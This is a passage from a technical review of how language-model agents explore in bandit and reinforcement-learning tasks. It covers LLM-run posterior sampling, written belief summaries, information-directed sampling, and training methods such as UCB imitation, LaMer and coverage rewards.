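Leaving out evidence can help a language model explore, although it would only hurt an ideal agent. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe a method by Giovanni Monea and colleagues that puts a random sample of past rounds into the prompt. A different sample each time can make a different arm look best, which adds some of the variety that the agent's choices otherwise lack. The method improved performance, but standard algorithms still did better.

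### Letting the model estimate its own uncertainty

A program can also compute a bonus from the model's own predictions. In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) ask a model several times to predict the reward of each arm in the current context. A program then adds the mean and standard deviation of each arm's predictions and chooses the arm with the highest sum. The model uses its knowledge of language to predict the rewards, and the program applies the exploration rule.

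They tested small models on film recommendations with six reward functions. Where rewards depended on features extracted from text, the version that asks about all arms in one prompt had a regret of 2.6, compared with 11.5 for a model that chose directly and 10.2 for LinUCB. Where rewards were linear in the numbers, LinUCB had a regret of 36.6, compared with 54.2 for the version that asks about each arm separately and 190.0 for direct choice. Direct choice did better than both versions on one of the six functions. There were only five runs of each.

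The spread of a model's answers partly reflects the temperature, as Berdica and colleagues acknowledge, so it isn't the same as a posterior standard deviation. A model that answered 0.5 every time for an untried arm would give that arm no bonus. The method is also expensive. On three text classification tasks, ordinary bandit algorithms that received the text as embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) often matched or beat the language models at a fraction of the cost.

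### Hidden states

Counts fail more fundamentally when the task has a state that the agent can't see. Suppose a machine pays out with probability 0.6 while it works and never pays out when it's jammed. It works at the start, has a 10% chance of jamming before each press, and stays jammed. One agent has seen three payouts followed by three failures, and another has seen the failures first. Both have the same summary, six presses with an average of 0.50. The second agent knows that the machine worked on the last press, so the next press pays out with probability 0.54. For the first agent, the chance that the machine still worked on the last press is about 24%, so the next press pays out with probability 0.13.

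The right summary here is the probability that the machine still works. In general, it is the agent's whole posterior over hidden states, which researchers call the belief state. *PABU* (2026) points out that some function can in principle turn any history into a sufficient belief state, but in practice nobody knows that function or the rules of the environment needed to derive it. *PABU* therefore trains a language model to write a compact belief in words and act on it.

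In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a separate program applies Bayes' rule to a given model of the environment, and the language model receives only the resulting posterior. The argument for this is that a text history can both leave out evidence that matters and include details, such as wording or order, that influence the language model but shouldn't. Someone must first specify the environment's states and probabilities, which is possible for the jamming machine but hard for most tasks people would give an agent.

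### Summaries that the agent writes

If nobody can specify the right statistic, the agent can write its own summary. *ABBEL* (2025) uses a simple loop that starts from a statement that there are no beliefs yet:

1. The model chooses an action from the instructions and its current summary.
2. The program carries out the action and returns an observation.
3. The model rewrites the summary, using the old one, the action and the observation.

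The model never gets the full history again, so anything it leaves out in step 3 is lost. This keeps the prompt short, but an early mistake can persist, much as an agent that abandons an arm never gets the evidence that would lead it to try that arm again.

Uncertainty is especially easy to lose. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) argues that free-text summaries reduce a belief to a single best guess. For the first agent above, that guess would be "the machine has jammed". Another press would then look worthless, and the agent would switch to another machine that pays 0.10 on average. But pressing the old machine is worth 0.13 and also tests whether it still works. *Agent-BRACE* therefore has the model write its beliefs as separate claims that express its uncertainty. A careful free-text summary could also record the 24% chance that the machine still works.

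The evidence on self-contained summaries outside bandits is mixed. *Seq@K* (2026), which tests models that retry tasks after feedback, compares full records of earlier attempts with summaries. Summarising made little difference in coding and on one other benchmark but lowered success on the rest, most consistently on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. An earlier answer can't be reduced to a count and an average the way bandit rewards can, and the model may need its exact wording to correct it.

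*LabBook* (2026) keeps both a summary and the full record. Its agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, repeatedly writes programs to solve an optimisation problem and gets a score for each. It rewrites a short set of notes as it goes and can retrieve earlier programs and results from a log. On a geometry problem, the agent scored 0.945 after 30 attempts, compared with 0.889 when the prompt contained every earlier program and 0.633 when it had only its notes, which was about as good as independent attempts with no memory. The order was the same on a delivery-routing problem.

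The full history also cost more than twice as much as the combination of notes and log. In one longer run, the agent went back to a program from attempt 33 after 44 further attempts and used it to produce a new best result. These are searches for one good solution, so *LabBook* doesn't show how the agent would trade information against reward in each round. The log does, however, let the agent recover from a bad summary, because options missing from the notes are still in the log and can be tried again.

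## Can a language model carry out posterior sampling step by step?

A summary gives a language model evidence about its options, but the model must still decide how much to explore, and recent models seem to do that badly. Designers can instead pick an algorithm that explores well and use the model only to carry out its steps. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) did this with posterior sampling in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*.

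### Sampling a whole environment

In tasks with states, the agent plays a series of episodes, each with a fixed number of moves. Malcolm Strens proposed a form of posterior sampling for such tasks in 2000, now known as posterior sampling for reinforcement learning. In each episode, the agent

1. draws a complete environment from its posterior, with a value for every unknown reward and transition probability,
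2. follows the best policy for that environment until the episode ends,
3. updates its posterior with everything it saw.

Keeping the same draw for the whole episode lets the agent carry out a plan that takes several moves. Suppose an agent in the Chain problem thinks there is a 50% chance that the far end, four moves away, is worth reaching. If it drew a new environment before every move, it would keep changing direction and reach the far end in four moves on only about 6% of attempts. With one draw per attempt, it chooses to move right throughout half of them and reaches the end on about 21%.

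Ian Osband, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 2013 that this method has low regret on average over the prior. Let $M$ be the true environment, $M_k$ the one the agent draws for episode $k$, and $\pi_k$ the best policy for $M_k$. Write $V^{\pi}_{M}$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$ over one episode, and $V^*_M$ for the highest such reward. Given the history, $M$ and $M_k$ have the same distribution, because the agent draws $M_k$ from its own beliefs about $M$. The best achievable reward is therefore the same in both on average, and the expected regret of the episode is

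$$\mathbb E\big[V^*_{M}-V^{\pi_k}_{M}\big]=\mathbb E\big[V^{\pi_k}_{M_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{M}\big].$$

The right-hand side is the difference between the policy's reward in the drawn environment and its reward in the real one. The agent sees the results of following this policy, so when the difference is large, the data correct its beliefs. The argument requires an accurate posterior and draws that follow it, but a regret bound still holds if the policy is only close to the best one for the drawn environment.

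### Three jobs for a language model

Arumugam and Griffiths give each step to a separate language model call.

| Call | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | the current written beliefs | one specific hypothesis about the environment |
| Policy | the hypothesis and the current state | an action |
| Update | the old beliefs and the latest results | new written beliefs |

The agent's beliefs are written as text that describes what it knows and how uncertain it is. Arumugam and Griffiths call this text a "posterior" for convenience but note that it isn't the true Bayesian posterior. The designers write the first version, and its wording affects what the model records later. For example, when the text described each button as Beta(1,1), the model kept counts of successes and failures in its updates. The prompts contain no instruction to explore.

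In Wordle, a word-guessing game, the hypothesis can name a possible hidden word instead of listing every reward and transition, because the word determines them all. Arumugam and Griffiths use a version in which the word has five different letters. The agent enters one letter at a time and learns whether that letter is in the right place, elsewhere in the word or absent. It has six guesses, which don't have to be real words, and each guess is one episode.

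Suppose the hidden word is "night". The first two episodes might go like this:

1. The initial beliefs are that all English words with five different letters are equally likely. The sampling call returns "white".
2. The policy call enters W, H, I, T and E in turn. W and E are absent, and the other three letters belong elsewhere.
3. The update call adds these facts to the beliefs.
4. The sampling call now returns "fight", which fits them. The policy call enters it and learns that F is absent and that the other four letters are in the right places.
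5. The update call records this, leaving "light", "might", "night", "right" and "sight", if we ignore rare words.

Each guess takes seven calls: one for sampling, five for letters and one for the update. The agent explores because it tries a different possible word each time, although in each policy call it acts as if the current hypothesis were true.

### Five buttons and the sampling temperature

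Arumugam and Griffiths first tested the agent on the 100-round button task, using GPT-4o for all three calls. They ran the agent 20 times at each of four temperatures for the sampling call, with the other two calls at temperature 1, and compared it with 1,000 runs of ordinary posterior sampling.

At a sampling temperature of 1, the agent was close to greedy in many runs. The sampling call tended to return hypotheses in which the button with the most successes so far was also the best. This did little harm to performance over 100 rounds, but Arumugam and Griffiths expect regret to grow in proportion to time in longer runs. Raising the temperature above 1 made the agent's suffix failures and minimum arm share more like those of ordinary posterior sampling. The policy call usually picked the best button under each hypothesis.

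At a temperature of 1.2, the agent had lower regret than ordinary posterior sampling, but this doesn't show that it sampled more accurately. Posterior sampling explores too much in short tasks, so an imperfect copy that explores slightly less can have lower regret. Picking the best of four temperatures after seeing the results also favours the language model, and Arumugam and Griffiths warn against sweeping claims from 20 runs.

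### RiverSwim

RiverSwim tests whether an agent will pass up a small, certain reward to look for a large one that is hard to reach. In the standard version, the agent starts at one end of a row of six states. Swimming downstream always works, and doing so in the first state gives a reward of 0.005. Swimming upstream succeeds 35% of the time and pushes the agent back 5% of the time, but the far end offers a reward of 1.

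To save money, Arumugam and Griffiths used three states and episodes of six moves. If those probabilities apply in the first two states, an agent that always swims upstream reaches the third in about 65% of episodes, while one that chooses directions at random reaches it in about 16%.

With GPT-4o, the agent did better than the other language model agents but still had nearly linear regret, meaning that it kept losing almost as much in later episodes as in early ones. With o1-mini, an early reasoning model, its regret flattened out and was about as low as that of classical posterior sampling, which a program carried out with exact Dirichlet distributions. (The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes.)

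The first version of the paper reported only the failure with GPT-4o, and Arumugam and Griffiths suggested there that a more advanced model might be enough to fix it. The later result with o1-mini supports this, but the temperatures changed along with the model. With GPT-4o, the sampling call ran at 0.5 and the other two at 0, whereas all three ran at 1 with o1-mini. A higher sampling temperature had already improved exploration in the button task, so part of the gain may have come from the higher temperatures.

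Two other agents did not improve like this with o1-mini. Reflexion, which writes advice to itself after each episode, tried to swim upstream, failed and settled for the small reward, and the new model made little difference. In-context reinforcement learning gives the model its past episodes and lets it choose actions. With GPT-4o, it found the best policy in just over 25% of runs and settled for the small reward in 60%. It did worse with o1-mini.

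The success with o1-mini ended when Arumugam and Griffiths added a fourth state and lengthened episodes to 20 moves, which made regret linear again. A full hypothesis needs a probability and a reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which makes 18 combinations with three states and 32 with four. They suspect that the longer text made it harder for the policy call to weigh the distant reward against the small one nearby. The policy call often chose poor actions even when the hypothesis was accurate. In the GPT-4o runs, it also sometimes misread the probabilities, for example by swapping two of them.

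### Tasks in ordinary language

Classical posterior sampling handles RiverSwim easily, so the language model adds nothing there. The model is more useful in tasks where nobody has written the environment down as a table.

One such task is to guess a lock's code of three different digits in eight tries, with the same kind of feedback as in Wordle. There are 720 possible codes, so a random guess has a 0.14% chance of being right. In 20 runs on the lock and 40 games of Wordle, posterior sampling with GPT-4o had lower regret than the other GPT-4o agents. Reflexion's early advice was only to try untested digits or letters, without a plan for doing so. Another agent, in-context policy iteration, estimates the value of each action from past data. It never received a reward and ended up acting at random.

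Switching to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, helped every agent Arumugam and Griffiths tested with it, but the best competing agent using DeepSeek-R1 was not significantly better than posterior sampling using GPT-4o. This suggests that a good exploration procedure can make up for a weaker model, though there were too few games to establish that the two agents were equally good. In the lock task, posterior sampling processed more text than Reflexion or in-context reinforcement learning, but it still had lower regret when Arumugam and Griffiths cut it off at the same amount of text.

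In the customer service task, a bandit with 20 rounds, the agent asks a simulated customer questions or suggests fixes until it solves the problem. GPT-4o wrote the prior as a list of possible causes with probabilities. When the true cause was missing from the list, the agent had no built-in way to recover, but the other agents still did not do significantly better. When the designers made sure the true cause was on the list, the agent did much better than the others. This second comparison is unfair because the other agents were not given a list containing the true cause.

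### Why posterior sampling can waste guesses

In the Wordle example, five words remain after "fight", and the agent has four guesses left. Posterior sampling tries the words one at a time, so it fails in one game out of five. A better plan is to guess "lmnrs", which can't win immediately but reveals the missing letter, so the agent is sure to win on its next guess. Posterior sampling never makes this guess because "lmnrs" can't be the hidden word.

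Information-directed sampling, a method by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy, allows such moves. For each action $a$, let $\rho(a)$ be its expected regret under the agent's beliefs and $I(a)$ the information it is expected to give about the best policy, in bits. The agent chooses its action probabilities $\pi(a)$ to minimise

$$\frac{\big(\sum_a\pi(a)\,\rho(a)\big)^2}{\sum_a\pi(a)\,I(a)}.$$

An action with a low immediate reward is therefore worth taking if it reveals enough. Arumugam and Griffiths tested this on a version of the revealing-arm bandit with ten ordinary arms. The revealing arm gives a reward of $1/(2j)$, where arm $j$ is the good arm. At the start, the two kinds of arm compare as follows.

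| Arm | Expected regret | Information | Regret squared ÷ information |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary arm | 0.90 | 0.47 bits | 1.73 |
| The revealing arm | 0.85 | 3.32 bits | 0.22 |

Pulling the revealing arm first leads to an expected total regret of 0.85, compared with 4.5 for posterior sampling.

In the language model version, one call estimates the regret of each action and another estimates how much information it would give. A program then minimises the ratio. In ten runs, this agent played the revealing arm and then the good one, which the posterior sampling version couldn't do. It also had lower regret on the lock, where it tested new digits instead of re-entering ones it already knew. However, the prompts helped. For the revealing-arm bandit, they stated that the best policy was worth exactly 1 and that incorrect actions can be informative.

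This first attempt considers only the information that an action gives immediately, which is enough for the lock but wouldn't be enough for the Chain problem. Information-directed sampling also isn't the Bayes-optimal policy, even with exact calculations, because the ratio doesn't include the number of rounds left. In the running example, it would always try the unknown arm first, even in a task with only one round, where the known arm is better.

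### Leaving only the predictions to the model

Sun and colleagues (ACL 2026) use the language model in bandit tasks only to predict each arm's reward from past results, and a classical algorithm chooses the arm. One version follows posterior sampling. Its randomness comes from the model's temperature, which the researchers lower over time so that the agent gradually stops exploring. Another version runs the model at temperature 0 and uses a separate rule to explore. They report that their method did better than letting the model choose arms directly, including in hard tasks where the descriptions of the arms gave no useful clues.

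This design is simpler than the one by Arumugam and Griffiths because the model never has to describe its uncertainty or plan several moves ahead. But a temperature schedule that doesn't depend on what the agent has observed can end exploration too early in a hard bandit and too late in an easy one, whereas the exact posterior narrows only as evidence arrives. Predicting the reward of single choices also wouldn't be enough in RiverSwim, where most moves upstream give no reward.

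The design can be no better than the model's predictions. For numerical contexts, a linear regression may be a better choice than a language model, since it beat every language model Harris and Slivkins tested. A language model is more useful when the options' descriptions contain information that a regression can't use.

### What the model contributes

The experiments show that the complete system can explore well, but they are weak evidence that the language model itself is a Bayesian agent. The exploration comes from the rule "draw a hypothesis and act on it", which the designers supplied. In the button task, a short program with a table of counts and a random number generator would do the same job. Arumugam and Griffiths draw the same distinction in their slides, where they call their design "an old RL [reinforcement learning] algorithm implemented by LLMs".

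The system's algorithm also prevents it from being Bayes-optimal. Even if all three calls worked perfectly, the system would still explore in the last round.

The results show that older models could keep adequate beliefs and use them in small tasks when the exploration method was chosen for them. This fits the evidence that recent reasoning models are better at judging what they have seen than at deciding what to find out next. But splitting the work also makes each call easier, which could explain part of the improvement. A test could give a single model the same written beliefs and let it choose freely. Any remaining advantage for the full system would then come from the sampling step.

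The design lets people see which step failed. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) argue that building agents from known algorithms makes them easier to interpret. In RiverSwim, for example, the researchers could see that the agent formed accurate hypotheses but then made bad moves, which pointed to a planning failure.

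### Do the written beliefs behave like a posterior?

An exact posterior is the same whether the agent updates after every result or once at the end, but a posterior that a language model writes out can differ. Arumugam and Griffiths found that the model was more likely to make mistakes or leave something out when it updated on a whole episode at once. Updating after each move made these errors much rarer but cost more to run. In a few RiverSwim runs, GPT-4o dropped a transition that the agent needed to reach the large reward, even though the prompt explicitly prohibited discarding knowledge, and the agent stopped learning.

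The hypotheses also stayed too uncertain. In RiverSwim, the language model counted visits correctly, but many of its hypotheses still gave noticeable probabilities to transitions that never happen, and included invented rewards. If a hypothesis gives a 5% chance that swimming downstream leads somewhere new with a reward of 1, that adds 0.05 to the expected reward per move, ten times the real downstream reward. The exact posterior would soon make this unlikely. With a Dirichlet prior of 0.1 for each of three possible next states, five identical results reduce the expected probability of each unseen transition to about 2%, and more than half of posterior samples put it below 0.1%.

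In the button task, by contrast, the hypotheses varied too little. After the ten example rounds in which blue had the best record, exact posterior sampling with uniform priors presses blue next with probability 0.38. If the sampling call always returned the average of each Beta distribution, the agent would be greedy and press blue every time. The prompt included an instruction not to return the averages, but at a temperature of 1 the model still came close to doing so in many runs.

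Raising the temperature is a crude correction because it makes less likely words and digits more common whatever the agent's beliefs are. If a model writes its favourite answer 90% of the time at temperature 1 and splits the rest equally among nine others, it writes the favourite about 81% of the time at temperature 1.2. That change need not match the width of the posterior, so a temperature that suits 100 rounds may be wrong for 1,000.

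The successes on Wordle and the lock are weak evidence that the spread is right. When feedback is never wrong and all remaining answers are equally likely, a model that always guessed its top-ranked remaining word would be as likely to be correct as one that sampled, and each wrong guess would still rule out a word. In a bandit, a bad run doesn't rule out an arm, so how often the agent returns to it depends directly on the spread.

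By default, a language model's samples are likely to have the wrong spread. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) shows that language models can't reliably sample even from simple distributions. They favour certain numbers, such as 42, and sometimes certain positions in a list. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), a benchmark of 11 models on 15 distributions, reports similar difficulties. Both papers concern sampling from stated distributions, which should be easier than sampling from a belief expressed in words.

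When the beliefs have an exact form, a random number generator would remove the problem. Strong models can use one through code or imitate one in their reasoning, but *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* warns that this adds a lot of overhead for agents that sample often, and that code with a fixed seed produces the same number every time. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that needs no outside tool. Earlier methods turn a random-looking string written by the model into a sample, which is biased because the model writes some characters more often than others. The new method reduces this bias by using two such strings.

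For the button task, a program could draw from the Beta distributions. It could also pick codes for the lock, because GPT-4o tended to list every remaining code in its written beliefs. In Wordle, GPT-4o recorded only letters and positions, not the possible words, so a program would need a dictionary to pick a word. No such dictionary exists for the causes of customer complaints, so the model has to supply the possible causes as well as their probabilities.

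## Can training make a language model explore?

Summaries and outside algorithms help a model explore only while someone supplies them. Training could instead change the model's weights so that it explores without them. In the ideal case, a network that maximises its total reward over many tasks becomes Bayes-optimal for those tasks. How far ahead the agent looks depends on which rewards that total includes.

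### One attempt or several

Most reinforcement learning for language model agents counts the reward within one episode, which here means one attempt at a task. Let $P(M)$ be the frequency of task $M$ in training, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma_{\text{step}}$ the discount factor for each step. Training then maximises

$$J_{\text{single}}(\pi)=\sum_M P(M)\;\mathbb E_{\pi,M}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma_{\text{step}}^{\,t}\,r_t\Big].$$

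The next attempt starts with an empty record, so information that would only have helped there earns nothing. The alternative is to give the agent several attempts at the same task, keep a record of the earlier ones in its prompt, and add up the rewards from all of them. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, do this in a method called LaMer. For $N$ attempts, the objective is

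$$J_{\text{cross}}(\pi)=\sum_M P(M)\;\mathbb E_{\pi,M}\Big[G_0+\gamma_{\text{traj}}\,G_1+\dots+\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,N-1}\,G_{N-1}\Big],$$

where $G_n$ is the discounted sum of rewards within attempt $n$, counting from 0, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ sets how much each further attempt counts.

Suppose each attempt in the running example consists of a single pull. Under the first objective, the agent always takes the known arm, because its expected reward is 0.55 and the unknown arm's is 0.50. Under the second, with LaMer's default settings of three attempts and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}=0.6$, trying the unknown arm first is worth 1.087, slightly more than the 1.078 from always taking the known arm. With only two attempts, exploring would be better only if $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ were above about 0.86.

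The second objective is the Bayes-adaptive one, with the training distribution as the prior. To see this, let $h$ be the record of everything the agent has seen so far, including earlier attempts. The agent doesn't know $M$, but its record determines a posterior:

$$P(M\mid h)\;\propto\;P(M)\prod_i P(o_i\mid M,h_i,a_i),$$

where $o_i$ is the $i$-th observation, including any reward, and $h_i$ is the record before action $a_i$. The probabilities of the agent's own actions cancel, because it chose them from the record without seeing $M$. Let $R_M(s,a)$ be the expected reward in task $M$, and let the superscript $(n)$ mark attempt $n$. Averaging over the tasks that fit each record then gives

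$$J_{\text{cross}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,n}\,\gamma_{\text{step}}^{\,t}\sum_M P(M\mid h_t^{(n)})\,R_M\big(s_t^{(n)},a_t^{(n)}\big)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the value of a policy in the Bayes-adaptive decision process, where the agent's beliefs are part of its state. A new attempt returns the agent to the starting position but leaves its beliefs unchanged. The best policy is therefore Bayes-optimal for a horizon of $N$ attempts, as long as the prompt keeps all the relevant information from earlier attempts.

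The first objective is the special case $N=1$. It still favours exploration when the agent can use what it learns before the episode ends. In a bandit, one episode contains all the rounds, so reward within a single episode is enough in principle to encourage exploration.

### Two meanings of "exploration"

Papers on this subject often use "exploration" for two things. During training, the model tries varied actions so that the training algorithm can adjust the weights to favor those that lead to higher reward. After training, when the weights are fixed, the model explores by taking actions to learn about its current task.

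An agent can explore a lot during training and not at all afterwards. For example, a program might try millions of random moves while learning a board game and then always play the move it rates highest. The reverse is harder, because training can't reward a model for trying an unfamiliar arm if the model never tries one.

### Copying UCB

The most direct way to train exploration is to show the model what a good algorithm does. Nie and colleagues ran UCB on tasks from BanditBench and trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict its choices from the histories it had seen. The loss is

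$$\mathcal L(\pi)=-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\pi(a^{\text{UCB}}\mid h)\big].$$

The training data for ordinary bandits came from 50 runs of UCB on a single kind of task. In the easy version, the bandit had five arms with a gap of 0.5 between the best arm and the rest, and each run lasted 300 rounds. In the hard version, it had 20 arms, a gap of 0.2 and 1,000 rounds. UCB chooses from the same history that the model receives, so copying it doesn't cause the self-delusion that can come from copying an expert who knows the answer.

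With raw histories, training on the hard version raised Flash's win rate from 27.7% to 65.6%, ahead of the larger, untrained Gemini 1.5 Pro but still well behind UCB. Nie and colleagues also put five UCB runs into the prompt as examples, without changing any weights. This raised Flash's win rate to at most 50.2% but made Pro worse.

Some of the gain carried over to harder tasks. After training only on the easy version, Flash had a win rate of 48.4% on hard bandits with 20 arms, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model with a summarised history. Training on the hard version still gave a higher overall win rate, 65.6% against 54.5%. Half of the 16 test tasks had normally distributed rewards, which neither set of training runs included, but the overall win rate doesn't show how much the model improved on those.

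Changing the format of the history reduced performance more. In film recommendation, Flash had a win rate of 89.3%, close to LinUCB's own, when both the training data and the test prompts contained LinUCB's estimates and bonuses. When the same trained model was given only the raw history, its win rate fell to 28.6%, no better than that of Flash trained on raw histories. The model had learned to use the estimates and bonuses it was given, but not to calculate them itself.

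UCB's choices don't depend on the number of rounds left, so even a model that copied it perfectly would play a 20-round task the same way as the first 20 rounds of a 1,000-round task.

### Learning from its own choices

Reinforcement learning doesn't tie the model to a teacher's strategy. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 on the results of their own choices in 50-round bandits. In each round, the model wrote up to 256 tokens of reasoning and then named an arm. Training made a response more likely if high rewards followed it over the rest of the run, and subtracted 5 from the reward if the model failed to name a valid arm. The tasks came from a pool of 512 bandits to keep the model from memorising which arms were good.

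Regret fell for both models. With ten arms, the untrained 2-billion-parameter model tried only about 40% of the arms in a run. This share fell during the first 10,000 training updates, then rose to 12 percentage points above its starting value after 30,000 updates. The early fall fits the theory that trying an unfamiliar arm helps only once the model has learned to use the result, but this pattern alone is not enough to confirm it.

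Training also weakened frequency bias. When the prompt repeated one action up to ten times, the small model chose the most frequent action 35% of the time after training, down from 70%. With many more repetitions, the rate remained high.

Schmied and colleagues then added a reward of 1 during training whenever the model tried an arm for the first time. The trained model tried about 70% of the arms, compared with 50% after ordinary training, and its regret fell further. The bonus was used only in training, so changing the training reward altered how the finished agent explores.

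But the bonus also changes what the model learns to maximise. In the last round of a task, an untried arm with an expected reward of 0.50 would count as 1.50 and beat a familiar arm with an expected reward of 0.55. A model that learned this objective perfectly would often try new arms even when it could not use what it learned from them. The bonus corrects for too little exploration in these bandits, but it doesn't teach the model when information is valuable.

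Requiring the agent to try every arm once at the start was a much simpler change, and it gave the largest improvement. With this requirement, the 27-billion-parameter model nearly matched UCB without any training. The model could apparently choose well among arms it had tried, but on its own it left too many untried.

Written reasoning was essential for reinforcement learning. Without it, the trained 2-billion-parameter model barely matched the untrained model with reasoning. With reasoning and a higher output limit of 512 tokens, it matched the trained 9-billion-parameter model.

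Imitation worked at least as well in these tasks. After training on 32,000 runs of UCB, the small model had about the same regret as UCB, whether or not the training data included written reasoning. Nie and colleagues used only 50 runs for each of their training sets, which may be one reason their model stayed further behind UCB.

All of these bandits had 50 rounds, so the results don't show how the trained models would explore in longer tasks. Schmied and colleagues also trained the small model on tic-tac-toe, where its average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. It received separate training for that game, so the improvement isn't evidence that the bandit training carried over.

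### Training across attempts

LaMer applies the cross-episode objective to tasks in which the agent gets up to three attempts from the same starting position. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. Training rewards the reflection according to how well that attempt goes. The trial ends after the first success, so the agent learns to find a solution quickly but never has to choose between searching further and repeating a solution that works.

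Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three tasks:

- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back,
- MineSweeper, in which numbers on opened cells give clues to where the mines are,
- Webshop, a simulated online shop in which the agent has to find a product that meets a description.

The strongest baseline, GiGPO, is a reinforcement learning method that counts reward within one attempt. It used the same number of attempts per training update as LaMer. The table shows how often each trained model succeeded within one or three attempts. "With record" means the GiGPO model's prompt also included its earlier attempts and reflections.

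| Task | GiGPO, 1 attempt | GiGPO, 3 attempts | GiGPO, 3 attempts with record | LaMer, 1 attempt | LaMer, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 47.9% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 74.0% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

LaMer leads the model that had the record, which is the fairest comparison, by 8, 14 and 15 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues' headline gains of 11, 19 and 14 points are larger or about the same because the baseline for those figures had no record. So most of the improvement comes from training the model to use several attempts rather than from giving it a memory.

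In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than the ordinary model on the first attempt and much better by the third. A longer horizon should produce this pattern, since an agent with more attempts left can give up some immediate success to gain information. A user who allows only one attempt on these tasks would be better off with the ordinary model.

The gain in Sokoban needs a different explanation. An ideal Bayesian agent would learn nothing from a failed attempt, because the whole board is visible and the prompt gives the rules. A language model can still learn that its plan was bad, because it can't work out every consequence in advance. In MineSweeper, however, a failed attempt can give the agent new information about the board, because hitting a mine reveals its location and the mines stay in place between attempts.

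Jiang and colleagues also measured how varied the agents' sequences of actions were. LaMer kept more of the untrained model's variety than ordinary training did. But the untrained model was the most varied and had the lowest success rates, so variety isn't a measure of useful exploration.

The best value of $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ was about 0.6 for Sokoban and Webshop and 0.9 for MineSweeper. Performance also depended on what the model could carry over from earlier attempts. LaMer succeeded in 80.5% of MineSweeper games within three attempts when its prompt included only its reflections on earlier attempts, compared with 69.5% when it included only the records of what it had done. A good summary seems to help here too, although the model writes this one itself.

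The evidence of transfer is better for LaMer than for the bandit methods. On the hardest boards, which had more boxes or mines than those in training, LaMer still beat ordinary training by about 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper. Jiang and colleagues also trained models on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a home, and tested them on two other kinds. Success rose from 58.1% to 81.0% on chores that involve cooling an object and from 36.0% to 50.2% on those that involve moving two objects.

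These new tasks had the same structure as the old ones, with a reward only for success and no lasting penalty for failure. The main tests also allowed at most three attempts, the number used in training. The printed prompts don't include the number of attempts left, so the agent can only guess it from its record and from what was usual in training. It remains untested whether the agent would explore more with ten attempts left, or stop exploring on its last. Training took about twice as long as for GiGPO because the attempts have to run one after another.

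### Rewarding coverage

Another approach is to pay the agent directly for finding things out. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, list facts about each environment that a good explorer should discover, such as the locations it can reach, important objects and what the agent can do with them. If the list has $m$ facts, $c_1,\dots,c_m$, the reward for an exploration run $\tau$ is the share it discovers:

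$$R(\tau)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1[c_i\text{ discovered in }\tau].$$

In the first test, untrained and ordinarily trained models had up to 100 steps to explore an environment without an assigned task. The environments were ALFWorld, the science simulation ScienceWorld, and TextCraft, where the agent has to discover recipes for making objects. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of the listed facts on average, but 18.8% after reinforcement learning on task success alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, the average fell from 22.2% to 12.6%. This is direct evidence that a training objective can make an agent better at its tasks and worse at exploring.

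Claude Opus 4.5, which had no special training for this test, found 89.5% of the facts. Giving Qwen3-4B what Claude had learned raised its success rate on later tasks by 8.6 points. So larger models don't necessarily share a weakness found in small ones, and newer versions of Claude already exist.

Ye and colleagues then alternated between task training and exploration training, with five task runs for every exploration run. The trained agent could either start on a task immediately or first explore without knowing the task, summarize what it found, and add the summary to its prompt. The table gives average success rates across the three environments.

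| Model and training | Starts at once | Explores first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, task reward only | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, task and coverage rewards | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, task reward only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, task and coverage rewards | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploring first helped only the models trained to do so, and by just over 2 points. That training brought a somewhat larger gain even without a separate exploration phase. In failed runs, the model with both kinds of training repeated the same action 24.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the other model. It also recovered from 20.1% of its errors, while the other model recovered from none. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning to react when an action fails.

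This objective doesn't measure the value of information. Every fact on the list counts equally, even if it would never affect a decision, and the agent loses no task reward by spending steps on exploration. Coverage is a reasonable substitute when the task isn't known yet, because almost any fact could turn out to matter. Once the agent has a task, it should look only for facts that could change what it does next, but the coverage reward gives it no reason to be selective.

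Someone also has to make the list of facts for the training environments, though the agent doesn't need one after training. To test transfer, Ye and colleagues moved objects, added distracting ones and changed the conditions for some actions in ALFWorld. The model with both kinds of training had the highest success rate in these altered versions when it explored first, and its success rate dropped the least from the original environment. But when an explorer took only ten steps before summarizing what it had found, the model that received the summary did worse than with no summary.

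### Changing course within an answer

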